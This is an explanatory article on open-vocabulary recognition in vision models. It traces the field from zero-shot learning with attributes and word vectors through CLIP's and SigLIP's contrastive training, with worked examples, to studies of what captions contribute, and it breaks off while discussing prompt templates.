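# Open-vocabulary learning: how models recognise categories they were not trained to label, and what this means for safety

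## Fixed label lists, unseen categories and the meaning of "open vocabulary"

Open-vocabulary learning lets a user give a machine learning model its categories as text at the time of use. The approach is most developed in computer vision. A warehouse operator can type "pallet, forklift, spilled liquid" and get back the matching parts of a camera image, even if nobody labelled spills in the model's training data. In the older closed-vocabulary approach, engineers fix the categories when they train the model, and the model can return only those.

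Closed vocabularies stay small because labels are expensive. COCO, a photo collection widely used to compare object detectors, has 80 categories. LVIS, another collection, has 1,203, according to *A Survey on Open-Vocabulary Detection and Segmentation* (Zhu and Chen, 2023). *Open-Vocabulary Object Detection Using Captions* (Zareian, Dela Rosa and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a detector needs at least thousands of hand-drawn boxes per category, so going from 600 categories to 60,000 would take about 100 times the resources.

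### What a fixed classifier can return

An ordinary image classifier ends in a layer with one output per category. Suppose engineers train one on photographs of dogs and bicycles. For each image, the network computes two scores, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the classifier receives a photograph of a deer, the scores might be 2 for "dog" and −1 for "bicycle". Softmax then gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or about 95% "dog". The two probabilities have to sum to 1, and the classifier has no output for anything other than dogs and bicycles.

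Adding an output for "deer" does not help by itself, because its weights are useless until someone trains them on pictures of deer. The output layer also contains no information that a deer is more like a dog than like a bicycle. In *DeViSE*, a 2013 paper from Google, Frome, Corrado and colleagues attributed the problem to such classifiers treating all labels as unrelated, so that nothing learned about one label can carry over to a new word.

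### Names as points in a space

The way out is to swap the numbered outputs for embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an image, an image region or a text. If images and category names have embeddings in the same space, classifying an image means finding the nearest name. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result, which ranges from −1 to 1.

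This example uses invented embeddings of three numbers each (real ones have hundreds). The deer photograph is at (2, 1, 2), the word "dog" at (2, −1, 2) and the word "bicycle" at (1, 2, −2). All three vectors have length 3. The photograph's similarity to "dog" is (4 − 1 + 4) / 9 = 0.78, and to "bicycle" it is (2 + 2 − 4) / 9 = 0. With only those two names to choose from, the model still answers "dog". If the word "deer" is added at (6, 2, 3), a vector of length 7, its similarity to the photograph is (12 + 2 + 6) / (3 × 7) = 0.95, and the model answers "deer". Adding a name to the query set, the list of names given to the model at use, changed the answer without any retraining.

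The example does not explain where the vector for "deer" comes from, or how photographs of deer are mapped close to it when the training set has no labelled deer.

### Descriptions in place of examples

Researchers worked for more than a decade on recognising categories for which a model had no labelled training examples, a problem they called zero-shot learning. Early methods relied on people to describe the categories. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied classification where the training and test categories do not overlap. They called this the normal situation, because the world has tens of thousands of kinds of object and labelled image collections exist for very few. Their test dataset, which the Institute of Science and Technology Austria hosts as *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*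 (2009), has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 numeric attribute values for each kind. A model can learn the attributes from pictures of some animals and then recognise another animal from its attribute values.

*Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, published the same year by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, gave the idea a general form. Their classifier first maps an input to a set of semantic features, then looks up the category whose known features lie closest. In their toy example the features are furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous and slow-moving, so a dog is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). They also proved that, with yes-or-no features, the number of wrong features the classifier is guaranteed to tolerate depends on how far the true category lies from its neighbours. That number is small for an animal whose features nearly match another's.

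In their experiment, nine people looked at 60 words with line drawings while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a system on 58 of the words and tested whether it could tell which of the other two a scan belonged to. With features from 218 questions that paid online workers had answered ("is it manmade?", "can you hold it?"), the system was right 80.9% of the time (guessing gives 50%). It did worse with features from word statistics in a large body of text, and was right 69.7% of the time.

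Text is much cheaper, though. Xian (2016) contrasts attributes, which need costly human annotation, with word vectors from freely available text, and it was word vectors that let zero-shot learning grow to thousands of categories. Frome and colleagues trained a language model on 5.7 million Wikipedia documents to predict the words near each word, which gives words from similar contexts similar vectors. Separately they trained a vision network on 1,000 labelled categories. Then they removed its softmax layer and trained a linear map M from its output v to the word vectors t, with this loss for each image:

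loss = Σ over wrong labels j of max(0, 0.1 − t(correct) · Mv + t(j) · Mv)

The loss is zero once the correct word scores higher than every wrong word by a margin of 0.1. All word vectors had length 1, so ranking them by this product gives the same order as cosine similarity. On the 1,000 familiar categories, the model nearly matched the ordinary classifier, with 54.9% of top guesses correct against 55.6%. It could also rank words for which it had no training pictures.

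### The pull of the familiar

The accuracy of Frome and colleagues' model depended heavily on the other names in the list. On the easiest of three test sets, with 1,589 candidate names that were all new to the vision model, it ranked the right name first 6.0% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for random guessing. When they added the 1,000 training labels to the candidates, the same model's accuracy on the same pictures fell to 0.8%.

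Palatucci and colleagues had already observed this effect. The held-out word ranked first among itself and the 59 training words in only 12 of 540 trials, compared with 9 expected by chance. The length of the list can hardly explain this, since with the same features the right word ranked first 26 times among 941 nouns.

Early zero-shot tests had mostly hidden the problem by offering only unseen categories as answers. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) tested several methods with both seen and unseen categories as possible answers, a setting called generalised zero-shot learning. It found that the methods almost always assigned images from unseen categories to seen ones. This is expected, because training only adjusts the map to place images near the vectors of seen categories, never near that of an unseen one such as "deer".

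The remedy in that study, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen category. Suppose "dog" is a seen category and "deer" an unseen one, and a deer photograph scores 0.82 for "dog" and 0.78 for "deer". With γ = 0.1, the "dog" score drops to 0.72 and the photograph is correctly labelled "deer". But a dog photograph that scores 0.86 for "dog" and 0.79 for "deer" is now labelled "deer" too. *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) interprets γ as a prior belief about how likely an unseen category is, which seems right. The constant shifts errors from one group to the other without adding any knowledge of what a deer looks like, so someone has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

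Word vectors are a poor guide to appearance because they reflect which words appear together in text. In the language model behind *DeViSE*, the nine nearest terms to "car" included "pickup truck" and "sedans", but also "dealership", which is a building. Zhu and Chen note more generally that vectors learned from text alone are not aligned with images. Zareian and colleagues give a second reason why word vectors work poorly for unseen categories. If training uses only a few dozen word vectors, many different maps from images to word vectors fit those points equally well, and most of them are wrong for other categories.

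### Letting captions in

The weakness was worst in object detection, where a system must draw a box around each object as well as name it. Zareian and colleagues tested detectors on COCO with 48 base categories, whose boxes were available for training, and 17 novel ("target") categories, whose boxes were withheld until the test. They measured average precision (AP), which summarises what share of a detector's boxes are right across all levels of recall. A box counted as right only if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. When each group was tested separately, the best earlier zero-shot detector scored 36.8 on base categories and 10.0 on novel ones. When the label list included both groups, its novel score fell to 4.12.

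They changed the training data. The system first learned to match words with image regions in captioned photographs, through a form of contrastive training. A caption costs far less than a set of boxes, and its writer can use any word. The detector then learned from the boxes of the 48 base categories. It scored 27.5 on the novel categories when the list contained only those, and 22.8 when it also contained the base categories.

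The comparison with earlier detectors is not quite fair because, as Zareian and colleagues acknowledge, those detectors had no captions to learn from. Their tests on variants of their own detector are better evidence. Without the caption stage, the detector scored 4.4 on novel categories. It scored 4.9 when they kept the visual network from that stage but discarded the learned map from image regions to words. Nearly all of the gain therefore depends on that map, which earlier methods had tried to learn from base categories alone.

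Two details limit the result. First, people had written the captions with care, and the captions described the same photographs that the detector later trained on. With 2.7 million image-caption pairs collected automatically from the web instead, the score on novel categories was 16.7. Second, both sets of captions mentioned all 17 novel categories. The researchers did not study words that were absent from the captions, and they conceded that their vocabulary was "not literally 'open'".

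The phrase "open vocabulary" is a little older. *Learning to discover and localize visual objects with open vocabulary* (2018) described a model that learned to locate objects from captions, without boxes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning*, trace the idea to earlier work that embedded pixels and word concepts together. Zareian and colleagues gave it its lasting form, in which the detector learns where objects are from boxes and what they are from language. According to Zhu and Chen, open-vocabulary methods differ from zero-shot ones because they may learn from language paired with images. If deer is an unseen category, strict zero-shot rules exclude any training image with a deer in it, even an unlabelled one in the background.

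### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers use "unseen" for three different situations, and a category can be unseen in one but familiar in another. Deer, for example, can be called unseen even when captions in the training data mention them and photographs show them.

"Base" categories are labelled in the annotated training set, and "novel" categories are not. The term *novel* is still in use, as in the subtitle of *Partition, Refine, and Detect* (2026), but a model may already have encountered a novel category in other data. For example, deer can be a novel category for a detector that has processed ten thousand captioned photographs of deer, provided that nobody labelled the deer with bounding boxes.

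A category may be rare or absent in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which usually runs on images and captions from the web. Examples include a delivery robot that went on sale after the images were collected and a laboratory instrument that hardly anyone photographs. For such categories, the model has no boxes and few or no captions to learn from. In the supplement to their paper, Zareian and colleagues argue for analysing how often a class occurs in pre-training separately from how often it occurs in the annotated data. "Zero-shot" means only that the model had no labelled examples for the task, and the concept may still have appeared any number of times in pre-training.

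Finally, a category may be missing from the query set. If a roadside camera runs with the list "car, bicycle, pedestrian", the model cannot return "dog" when a dog appears, even if it was trained on a million dogs with boxes and captions. In the toy example above, removing "deer" from the list changes the photograph's label back to "dog", at 0.78, although no embedding has changed. More training data does not fix this, because the fault is in the list. None of the experiments described so far tested this case, because the correct name was always among the candidates, even when *DeViSE* had to choose from 21,841.

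### Open vocabulary, open set, open world

Three research fields with similar names differ in what they count as the right response to an unfamiliar object. For example, the base categories, written C_B, might be "dog" and "bicycle", and a deer might appear in the picture.

In open-vocabulary recognition somebody supplies the word "deer", and the right output is "deer". In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the answer must come from C_B ∪ C_N, where C_N is the set of novel categories. In open-set recognition nobody has supplied the word. The answer must come from C_B ∪ {u}, where u is a single label, "unknown", that serves for deer, sofas and fallen branches alike. The system has to reject the deer and need not say what it is. Open-world learning begins the same way and carries on: a person labels the rejected objects, "deer" joins the known categories, and the system learns it without retraining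 from scratch and, ideally, without forgetting dogs. (A neighbouring field, out-of-distribution detection, looks for any input unlike the training data. Zhu and Chen note that this can include a pencil sketch of a dog, though most of the work concerns new categories.)

The open-vocabulary definition does not include u, so a model can score very well on an open-vocabulary benchmark and still label every deer "dog" whenever "deer" is missing from the list. Detectors can partly avoid this by assigning a region to the background. In the detector of Zareian and colleagues, the background has an all-zero embedding, which gives it the same score for every region. If a region resembles none of the listed names, they all score lower than the background and the detector discards the region. But it discards grass and sky in the same way, so nothing warns the user when an unlisted deer is treated as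 background.

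## How captions teach a model to match images and words

An open-vocabulary model can use the word "deer" only if training has placed the word's embedding near those of deer photographs. Most current models learn this from web captions. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. The earlier *DeViSE* learned word vectors from text alone, then fitted images to those fixed vectors. CLIP trains its image and text models together from scratch, so the photographs also shape the word embeddings.

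### From writing captions to matching them

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found existing collections of captioned images too small or too messy. COCO had about 100,000 training photos. YFCC had 100 million photos from the website Flickr, but many of their titles were just file names, and only 15 million photos had usable English text. So they collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Their list of 500,000 search queries started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common words would not dominate the collection.

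The researchers first trained a model to write each caption word by word. It learned slowly, because a photo of a deer may carry the caption "red deer stag", "Sunday walk" or "look who came to breakfast", and the model can't tell which from the picture. They measured progress by how quickly a model came to recognise the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A model that predicted only which words a caption contained, ignoring their order, learned three times faster. They then replaced word prediction with a task in which the model received a batch of images and captions and had to match each caption to its image. This made training four times as efficient as predicting words without their order.

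### One training step

CLIP has two encoders, networks that produce embeddings, one for images and one for text. A linear map brings each encoder's output into a shared space. The model then scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding is their cosine similarity.

Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities:

| | "a deer in the mist" | "our dog at the lake" | "my new bicycle" |
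|---|---|---|---|
| deer photo | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| dog photo | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| bicycle photo | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The real pairs are on the diagonal, and the other six cells are mismatches. A batch of N real pairs gives N² − N mismatches.

Each row is now a classification problem, with the captions as the categories. The model multiplies the similarities by a scale s, here 10, and applies softmax. For the deer photo, the scaled values are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5. Raising e to each gives 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6, so the three captions get probabilities of 59%, 36% and 5%. The loss for the row is the negative logarithm of the right caption's probability, which here is −log 0.59 = 0.52. The dog photo's caption gets 67%, for a loss of 0.41, and the bicycle photo's caption gets 88%, for a loss of 0.12. The average loss over the rows is 0.35.

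The same calculation then runs down the columns, with a caption looking for its photo. The deer caption gives the deer photo 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4 + 1.6) = 69%, for a loss of 0.37. The other two columns have losses of 0.55 and 0.12, and the average is again 0.35. Rows and columns generally differ, because a photo can be easy to match with its caption while the caption also fits other photos. CLIP's loss is the mean of both directions. With c(i, j) for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, it is:

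loss = −(1 / 2N) Σ over i of [ log( e^(s·c(i,i)) / Σ over j of e^(s·c(i,j)) ) + log( e^(s·c(i,i)) / Σ over j of e^(s·c(j,i)) ) ]

For this batch the result is 0.35. A model that guessed would score log 3 = 1.10.

Training then changes both encoders slightly to lower the loss. The push on each cell is the difference between its probability and the correct value. In the deer photo's row, the right caption has 59% and should have 100%, so the upward push is 0.41. The dog caption has 36% and should have 0%, so the downward push is 0.36. For the bicycle caption, it is only 0.05. A wrong caption that is easily confused with the right one (a hard negative) therefore changes the model about seven times as much here as an obviously wrong one. Large batches are more likely to contain hard negatives, which is one reason CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. Radford and colleagues compare each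 step to a new classification dataset with 32,768 categories, each described in words and illustrated by a single image.

Nobody tells the model that "deer" is a category. But captions with the word "deer" keep turning up beside photos with deer in them, and the text encoder lowers the loss by giving all those captions something in common that the photos share. (Word order would make no difference in the batch above, since the nouns are enough to tell the captions apart.)

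The scale s is the inverse of the temperature. Scaling is necessary because cosines cannot exceed 1. Without it, even if the right caption had a similarity of 1 and the other 32,767 had −1, the best possible scores, softmax would give the right caption a probability of only about 0.02%. With s = 100, softmax would give the deer photo's own caption in the example a probability of 99%. CLIP learns the scale along with everything else, starting from about 14 (a temperature of 0.07). The researchers capped it at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

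Training the largest Vision Transformer version of CLIP took 12 days on 256 graphics processors. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The best CLIP model correctly named 76.2% of ImageNet's test photos without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. The previous attempt at the same test reached 11.5%, but used far less data and computing power.

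### Judging each pair by itself

The loss contains an assumption that is often false. It treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, so if a batch contains two photos of dogs by a lake, training pushes each photo away from a caption that describes it perfectly well. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call the assumption noisy and imperfect but keep it. They changed the arithmetic. Their model, SigLIP, treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this caption belongs to this image. The function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), called a sigmoid, turns the score into a probability:

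loss = −(1 / N) Σ over i and j of log σ( z(i,j) · (s·c(i,j) + b) )

Here z is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch, and b is a learned offset. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on b. The version here follows the paper's own code, and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) writes it the same way.)

For the deer photo above, with s = 10 and b = −2.5, the scores are 0.5, 0 and −2, and the probabilities are 62%, 50% and 12%. They can add up to more than 100%, in this case 124%, because the model judges each caption separately. All three could also be low, which softmax does not allow. That could matter for an object that fits none of the listed words, but the main tests of SigLIP were classification and retrieval, where a right answer is always available.

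The offset b is needed because mismatches vastly outnumber real pairs. Early in training, similarities are near 0, so without b every cell would get a probability of 50% and add 0.69 to the loss. In a batch of 32,768, the wrong captions would together add about 22,700 per image, and the first training steps would mostly push all scores down. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues start b at −10, which cuts the wrong captions' contribution to about 1.5 and raises the right one's to 10.

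In practice, the sigmoid loss saves memory. Softmax needs the totals of whole rows and columns to compute its probabilities. The sigmoid loss is a plain sum over cells, so each chip can work on a small block and pass captions on to the next. Four of Google's TPU-v4 chips could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with softmax. In a variant with a fixed image encoder, the researchers could increase the batch to a million pairs, but this brought little benefit. When they trained both encoders, SigLIP did best with 32,000 pairs per batch. The softmax version did best with 98,000, but still did not beat SigLIP. Both did worse with batches of 307,000.

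When SigLIP outperforms CLIP, the loss is not necessarily the only reason. *TRACE* (2026) tested how well models connect abstract silhouettes with language. The large SigLIP model got 39.5% right at the first attempt, more than twice the score of one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. But the SigLIP model also cuts images into smaller patches than that CLIP model and learned from different data, and the study did not separate the effects of loss, patch size and training data. In a controlled comparison of the two losses on the same data, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues found that the sigmoid had a clear advantage in small batches and a slight one in large batches.

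### What has changed since

Newer models still learn by matching images with captions, and mostly add other training to this. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 (2025) adds two kinds of training that use no text. In self-distillation, the model learns to reproduce its own outputs from a different view of the image. In masked prediction, it fills in hidden parts of the image. Both should help the model learn where things are, which a caption for the whole image hardly teaches. Measurements in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) fit this. At the same model size and resolution, SigLIP 2 scored one point higher than SigLIP on classifying ImageNet photos (87.5 against 86.5), but 4.6 points higher on labelling the individual pixels of a scene (41.1 against 36.5).

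Two other 2025 models come from Meta. MetaCLIP 2 extends the selection of training pairs from English captions to captions worldwide. Perception Encoder's main finding is its subtitle: "The best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network". If so, the last layer, which training ties to the captions, does not hold everything the network has learned about an image.

SigLIP 2 is still widely used, and no successor has replaced the basic method of training two encoders on noisy image-text pairs. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of an image encoder with a language model that answers questions about pictures, and the top nine all use a version of SigLIP 2. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends SigLIP 2 to video and sound with a single set of weights, but still calls the two-encoder method the dominant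 approach.

### Captions or more varied pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what the captions contributed. It coped unusually well with changed test pictures. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers built to mimic ImageNet's original one, but CLIP lost 6. Many people attributed this to learning from language.

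Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. Models that are more accurate on the original pictures also tend to do better on changed ones, so the researchers measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the changed pictures minus the accuracy expected from an ordinary ImageNet classifier that does equally well on the originals. For example, if ordinary classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

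To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photos came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on the pictures with this text, using CLIP's approach, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels, using the same type of image encoder for both. The model trained on captions was no more robust than the one trained on labels, and it was much less accurate, with 31.5% on ImageNet. Flickr users write about many things besides what is in the picture. When the researchers replaced the Flickr text with plain sentences of the form "a photo of a" plus the category name, accuracy rose to 50.5%, about the same as with labels (48.7%).

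The other test did the opposite, removing nearly all the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robust models. The researchers started with an image encoder trained on the 15 million YFCC photos without any text. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names, discarded the rest of the text, and trained an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photos whose captions contained exactly one category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photos and their full captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

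The other possible explanations also failed. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone is not the explanation. More than a hundred variations of the prompts made no real difference, nor did contrastive training on ImageNet pictures. The remaining explanation is the variety of the images. Captions helped indirectly, because they made it possible to train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures that nobody would have labelled.

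I don't think these results settle the matter for the original CLIP or give a precise figure for it, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data and the models in these experiments were far less accurate.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) gives the finding some outside support. It describes separate experiments, also with low-accuracy models, in which robustness could again be understood only after controlling for the pre-training data.

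The experiment with 1.7 million photos also needed captions to supply the category names. The resulting classifier covered 953 ImageNet categories, and a user could not have added another by typing its name.

### The same pictures with and without captions

Besides robustness, a model can be judged by how useful its embeddings are for new tasks. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* to compare CLIP training with SimCLR, an image-only method. Both methods pull matching pairs together and push mismatched ones apart, but CLIP pairs each image with a caption, while SimCLR pairs it with an altered copy of itself (cropped, flipped, recoloured or blurred). With the same pictures, alterations and type of image encoder, the main remaining difference is whether the second half of each pair is text.

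They then froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its embeddings for each of 12 other datasets, including ones of aircraft, flowers and pets. This measures the quality of the embeddings but not the model's ability to name categories, because the linear classifiers learn their categories from labelled examples.

Captions helped a little when the models were trained on about 120,000 COCO photos. CLIP, which learns from captions, averaged 57.5% on the 12 datasets, and SimCLR, which learns from images alone, averaged 56.0%. COCO has five captions for every photo, and CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when the researchers picked one at random each time instead of always using the same one.

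With 100,000 photos from Flickr, the result reversed, and SimCLR scored 55.5% to CLIP's 34.7%. COCO's captions come from paid writers who were told to describe the important parts of the scene ("A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard"), while Flickr photographers title their photos however they like. To test whether the text caused CLIP's low score, the researchers used BLIP, a model that writes captions, to produce new ones for the same Flickr photos. CLIP's score rose to 54.8%, and to 58.8% with five captions per photo. This shows that the photos were not the problem, although the method relied on more than these 100,000 photos because BLIP had itself learned from a great many captioned images.

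More data also made up for poor captions. With 500,000 Flickr photos and their original text, CLIP scored 58.8% and SimCLR 55.4%. Adding more images improved SimCLR only a little, and the researchers concluded that captions can be worth more than any number of additional images.

That conclusion has not aged well. Their largest training sets had two million images, and SimCLR was a fairly early method.

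### Two billion pictures without text

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison at a thousand times the scale. They trained CLIP models on two billion image-text pairs and image-only models on the same images without the text. Their image-only method was DINOv2, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. Both kinds of model had from 1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

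The main test was 16 benchmarks of questions about pictures. An image encoder cannot answer questions alone, so the researchers connected each encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B, and trained the combination on example questions and answers while keeping the encoder frozen.

At 2 billion parameters CLIP was still ahead, averaging 53.0 against the image-only model's 50.8. Nearly all of its lead came from reading text and charts, where it scored 36.1 against 26.8. But CLIP stopped improving at around 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and had the better average from 5 billion upwards. The largest image-only model also beat MetaCLIP, a widely used CLIP-type model, on classification and on labelling pixels.

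The gap in reading text depended on the choice of images. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model without captions on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score for text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above CLIP's.

Good visual features do not require captions, at least at this scale, but the image-only model scored lower than the best captioned models. At low resolution, the image-only model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 55.2, while SigLIP 2, with about 400 million, averaged 56.3. At the higher resolutions each was tested with, they scored 59.9 and 62.0. The comparison is uneven because SigLIP 2 was much smaller but processed more than five times as many examples in training.

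The term "language-free" also needs qualifying, because language helped to choose the two billion images, which came from the MetaCLIP collection. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) explains that MetaCLIP's makers drew up a list of queries from Wikipedia and the dictionary-like database WordNet, looked for image-caption pairs whose captions contained them, and limited how many pairs each query could contribute. The image-only models never received captions, but their training images had been balanced using captions. A vision-language model did the sorting for the smaller set of charts and documents. It remains an open question whether two billion images chosen without any text would have worked as well, and Fan and colleagues left uncurated data for later work.

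### Adding words to a finished vision model

An image-only model has no text encoder, so it cannot take a query set, but a text encoder can be added later. In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) took a trained image encoder, locked its weights, and trained only a text encoder, using the same contrastive loss as CLIP. This training moves the text embeddings towards the fixed image embeddings.

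One might expect that letting the image encoder adapt would work better. In a comparison on four billion pairs, it worked much worse:

| Image encoder | ImageNet accuracy without labelled examples |
|---|---|
| finished, then locked | 70.1% |
| finished, then free to change | 57.2% |
| trained from scratch | 50.6% |

The unlocked encoder fit the captioned training data better, but it became worse on other data, including COCO's captions, and its embeddings became less useful for learning new categories from a few examples. It seems that noisy web captions are good enough for attaching words to visual features but can damage features that are already good. The advantage of locking the encoder was less clear for finding the right image for a caption, where unlocked encoders sometimes did better after very long training.

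The best LiT model reached 85.2% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 76.2%, but its image encoder had learned from an enormous private collection of labelled pictures, so the result is weak evidence about learning without labels. The researchers also ran a smaller, more informative experiment, using 15 million YFCC image-text pairs to train text encoders to match several image encoders of the same design. Two of these image encoders, DINO and MoCo-v3, had trained on ImageNet's pictures without labels or captions, and they reached 55.5% and 55.4%. Another, which had trained on a broad set of labelled categories, reached 55.9%. In the study by Fang and colleagues, a CLIP model with the same image encoder design, trained from scratch on the same pairs, reached 37.9%. Part of DINO and MoCo-v3's lead over CLIP is an artefact, because they had already processed ImageNet's training pictures.

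An encoder trained only on labelled places, such as kitchens and beaches, reached just 28.5%. A text encoder can attach words only to distinctions that the image encoder makes. If a locked image encoder gives red deer and roe deer the same embedding, training the text encoder on more captions will not separate them.

Jose and colleagues adapted this method for DINOv2 and called the result dino.txt. Locking the encoder had worked poorly for tasks that depend on detail, such as labelling pixels, because the contrastive loss only compares a whole image with a whole caption. They added two small trainable layers on top of the frozen encoder, which let the features adjust somewhat to captioned data. They also changed the image embedding. A Vision Transformer produces one embedding for the whole picture and one for each patch, and CLIP-style training normally uses only the whole-picture embedding.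 dino.txt appends the average of all the patch embeddings to it, so the image embedding is twice as long, as is the text embedding.

Because the average depends on every patch, training also adjusts the patch embeddings to fit the text. To outline a deer, the model compares the second half of the embedding for "deer" with each patch embedding separately and labels the matching patches as deer. This training doesn't require hand-drawn outlines.

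The successor model, which Siméoni (2025) presents in *DINOv3*, has the same addition. It is a vision model trained on images, and alignment to text is one of the steps that follow the main training. Researchers now build on the model for open-vocabulary tasks. *dinov3.seg* (2026) uses it to label pixels, and *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) uses it to recognise what people are doing with objects.

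### Whether naming needs language

These results suggest that a model can learn to recognise things from images alone and needs language only to name them. The second part of this claim needs closer examination.

A model trained on images alone cannot learn which group of pictures goes with the word "deer". Suppose English speakers had always called deer "dogs" and dogs "deer". Every photograph would look the same, apart from the writing on signs, and the model would end up with the same embeddings. The information about which word goes with which pictures therefore has to come from another source, such as captions.

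The exception for signs is larger than it may seem, because about half of the web images Fan and colleagues used contained some text. A model trained on enough pictures of zoo enclosures could learn that a certain animal tends to appear near certain letter shapes. It would then have linked a word to a thing without captions, but it would still have no way to take a typed query.

Fan and colleagues also used matching pictures and captions from Wikipedia to measure how closely the embeddings of their image-only models corresponded to those of Llama language models, which had never been connected to them. The correspondence grew as the image models trained on more pictures. If both kinds of model arrange concepts in a similar way, it might be possible to align the two arrangements and match names to images without any paired examples. The researchers did not try this, and their measurement relied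 on knowing which caption belonged to which picture. They say the main limitation of their models is that they cannot classify images by name without further training.

Someone can also teach a vision model to recognise deer without sentences, by fitting a linear classifier to a few labelled photos. Radford and colleagues found that, on CLIP's own embeddings, typing the category names worked about as well as training on four labelled images per category, averaged over 20 datasets. For individual datasets, the equivalent number ranged from less than one image to 184. Since four photos per category is not many, labels would do nearly as well as language for a fixed list of a few dozen categories.

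They would not give an open vocabulary, though, because each new category would need its own photos. Language lets a model recognise a category without any labelled example, since the text encoder has learned the word from captions, along with many thousands of others. The claim holds in that form. None of the image-only models could recognise a new category by name until someone had trained them further on images paired with text, and LiT shows that 15 million noisy pairs can be enough to give a model some of this ability.

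The captions also determine which words work well. According to Santurkar and colleagues, people seldom restate in a caption what anyone can see in the photo. A puddle on the floor may appear in many pictures but very few captions, so a model could represent it quite accurately and still respond poorly to the words "spilled liquid".

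## How a list of words becomes a classifier

Once CLIP can match photographs with captions, it can be used as a classifier without further training. A user writes a short text for each category, and the model picks the text that best matches the photograph. Accuracy depends on how the user words the texts and on which other categories are included.

### From names to weights

Suppose the query set is "deer", "dog" and "bicycle". The text encoder turns each name into an embedding, and the image encoder does the same for a photograph of a deer. The similarities in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

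| Name | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | e^(score − 31) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deer | 0.31 | 31 | 1 | 98.2% |
| dog | 0.27 | 27 | 0.0183 | 1.8% |
| bicycle | 0.22 | 22 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The model multiplies the similarities by the scale it learned in training, here 100, and applies softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the top score from all three simplifies the arithmetic without changing the result. The values in the fourth column add up to 1.0184, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities.

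The 98.2% comes from a lead of just 0.04 in similarity. The probability reflects how much better "deer" fits than the other names on this list. If the user added "elk" with a similarity of 0.30, the probability of "deer" would fall to 72%, even though the photograph's similarity to "deer" would be unchanged.

The text embeddings act as the weights in an ordinary classifier's last layer. If they form the rows of a matrix W, and v is the image embedding, the scores are 100 · Wv. An ordinary classifier learns W from labelled photographs, while CLIP's text encoder produces it from words. The user can compute W once, store it and apply it to millions of photographs. Adding a new name only requires adding a row.

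### Sentences instead of single words

CLIP's training captions were mostly full sentences, so a lone word is an unusual input. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points when they put each class name into the template "A photo of a {label}."

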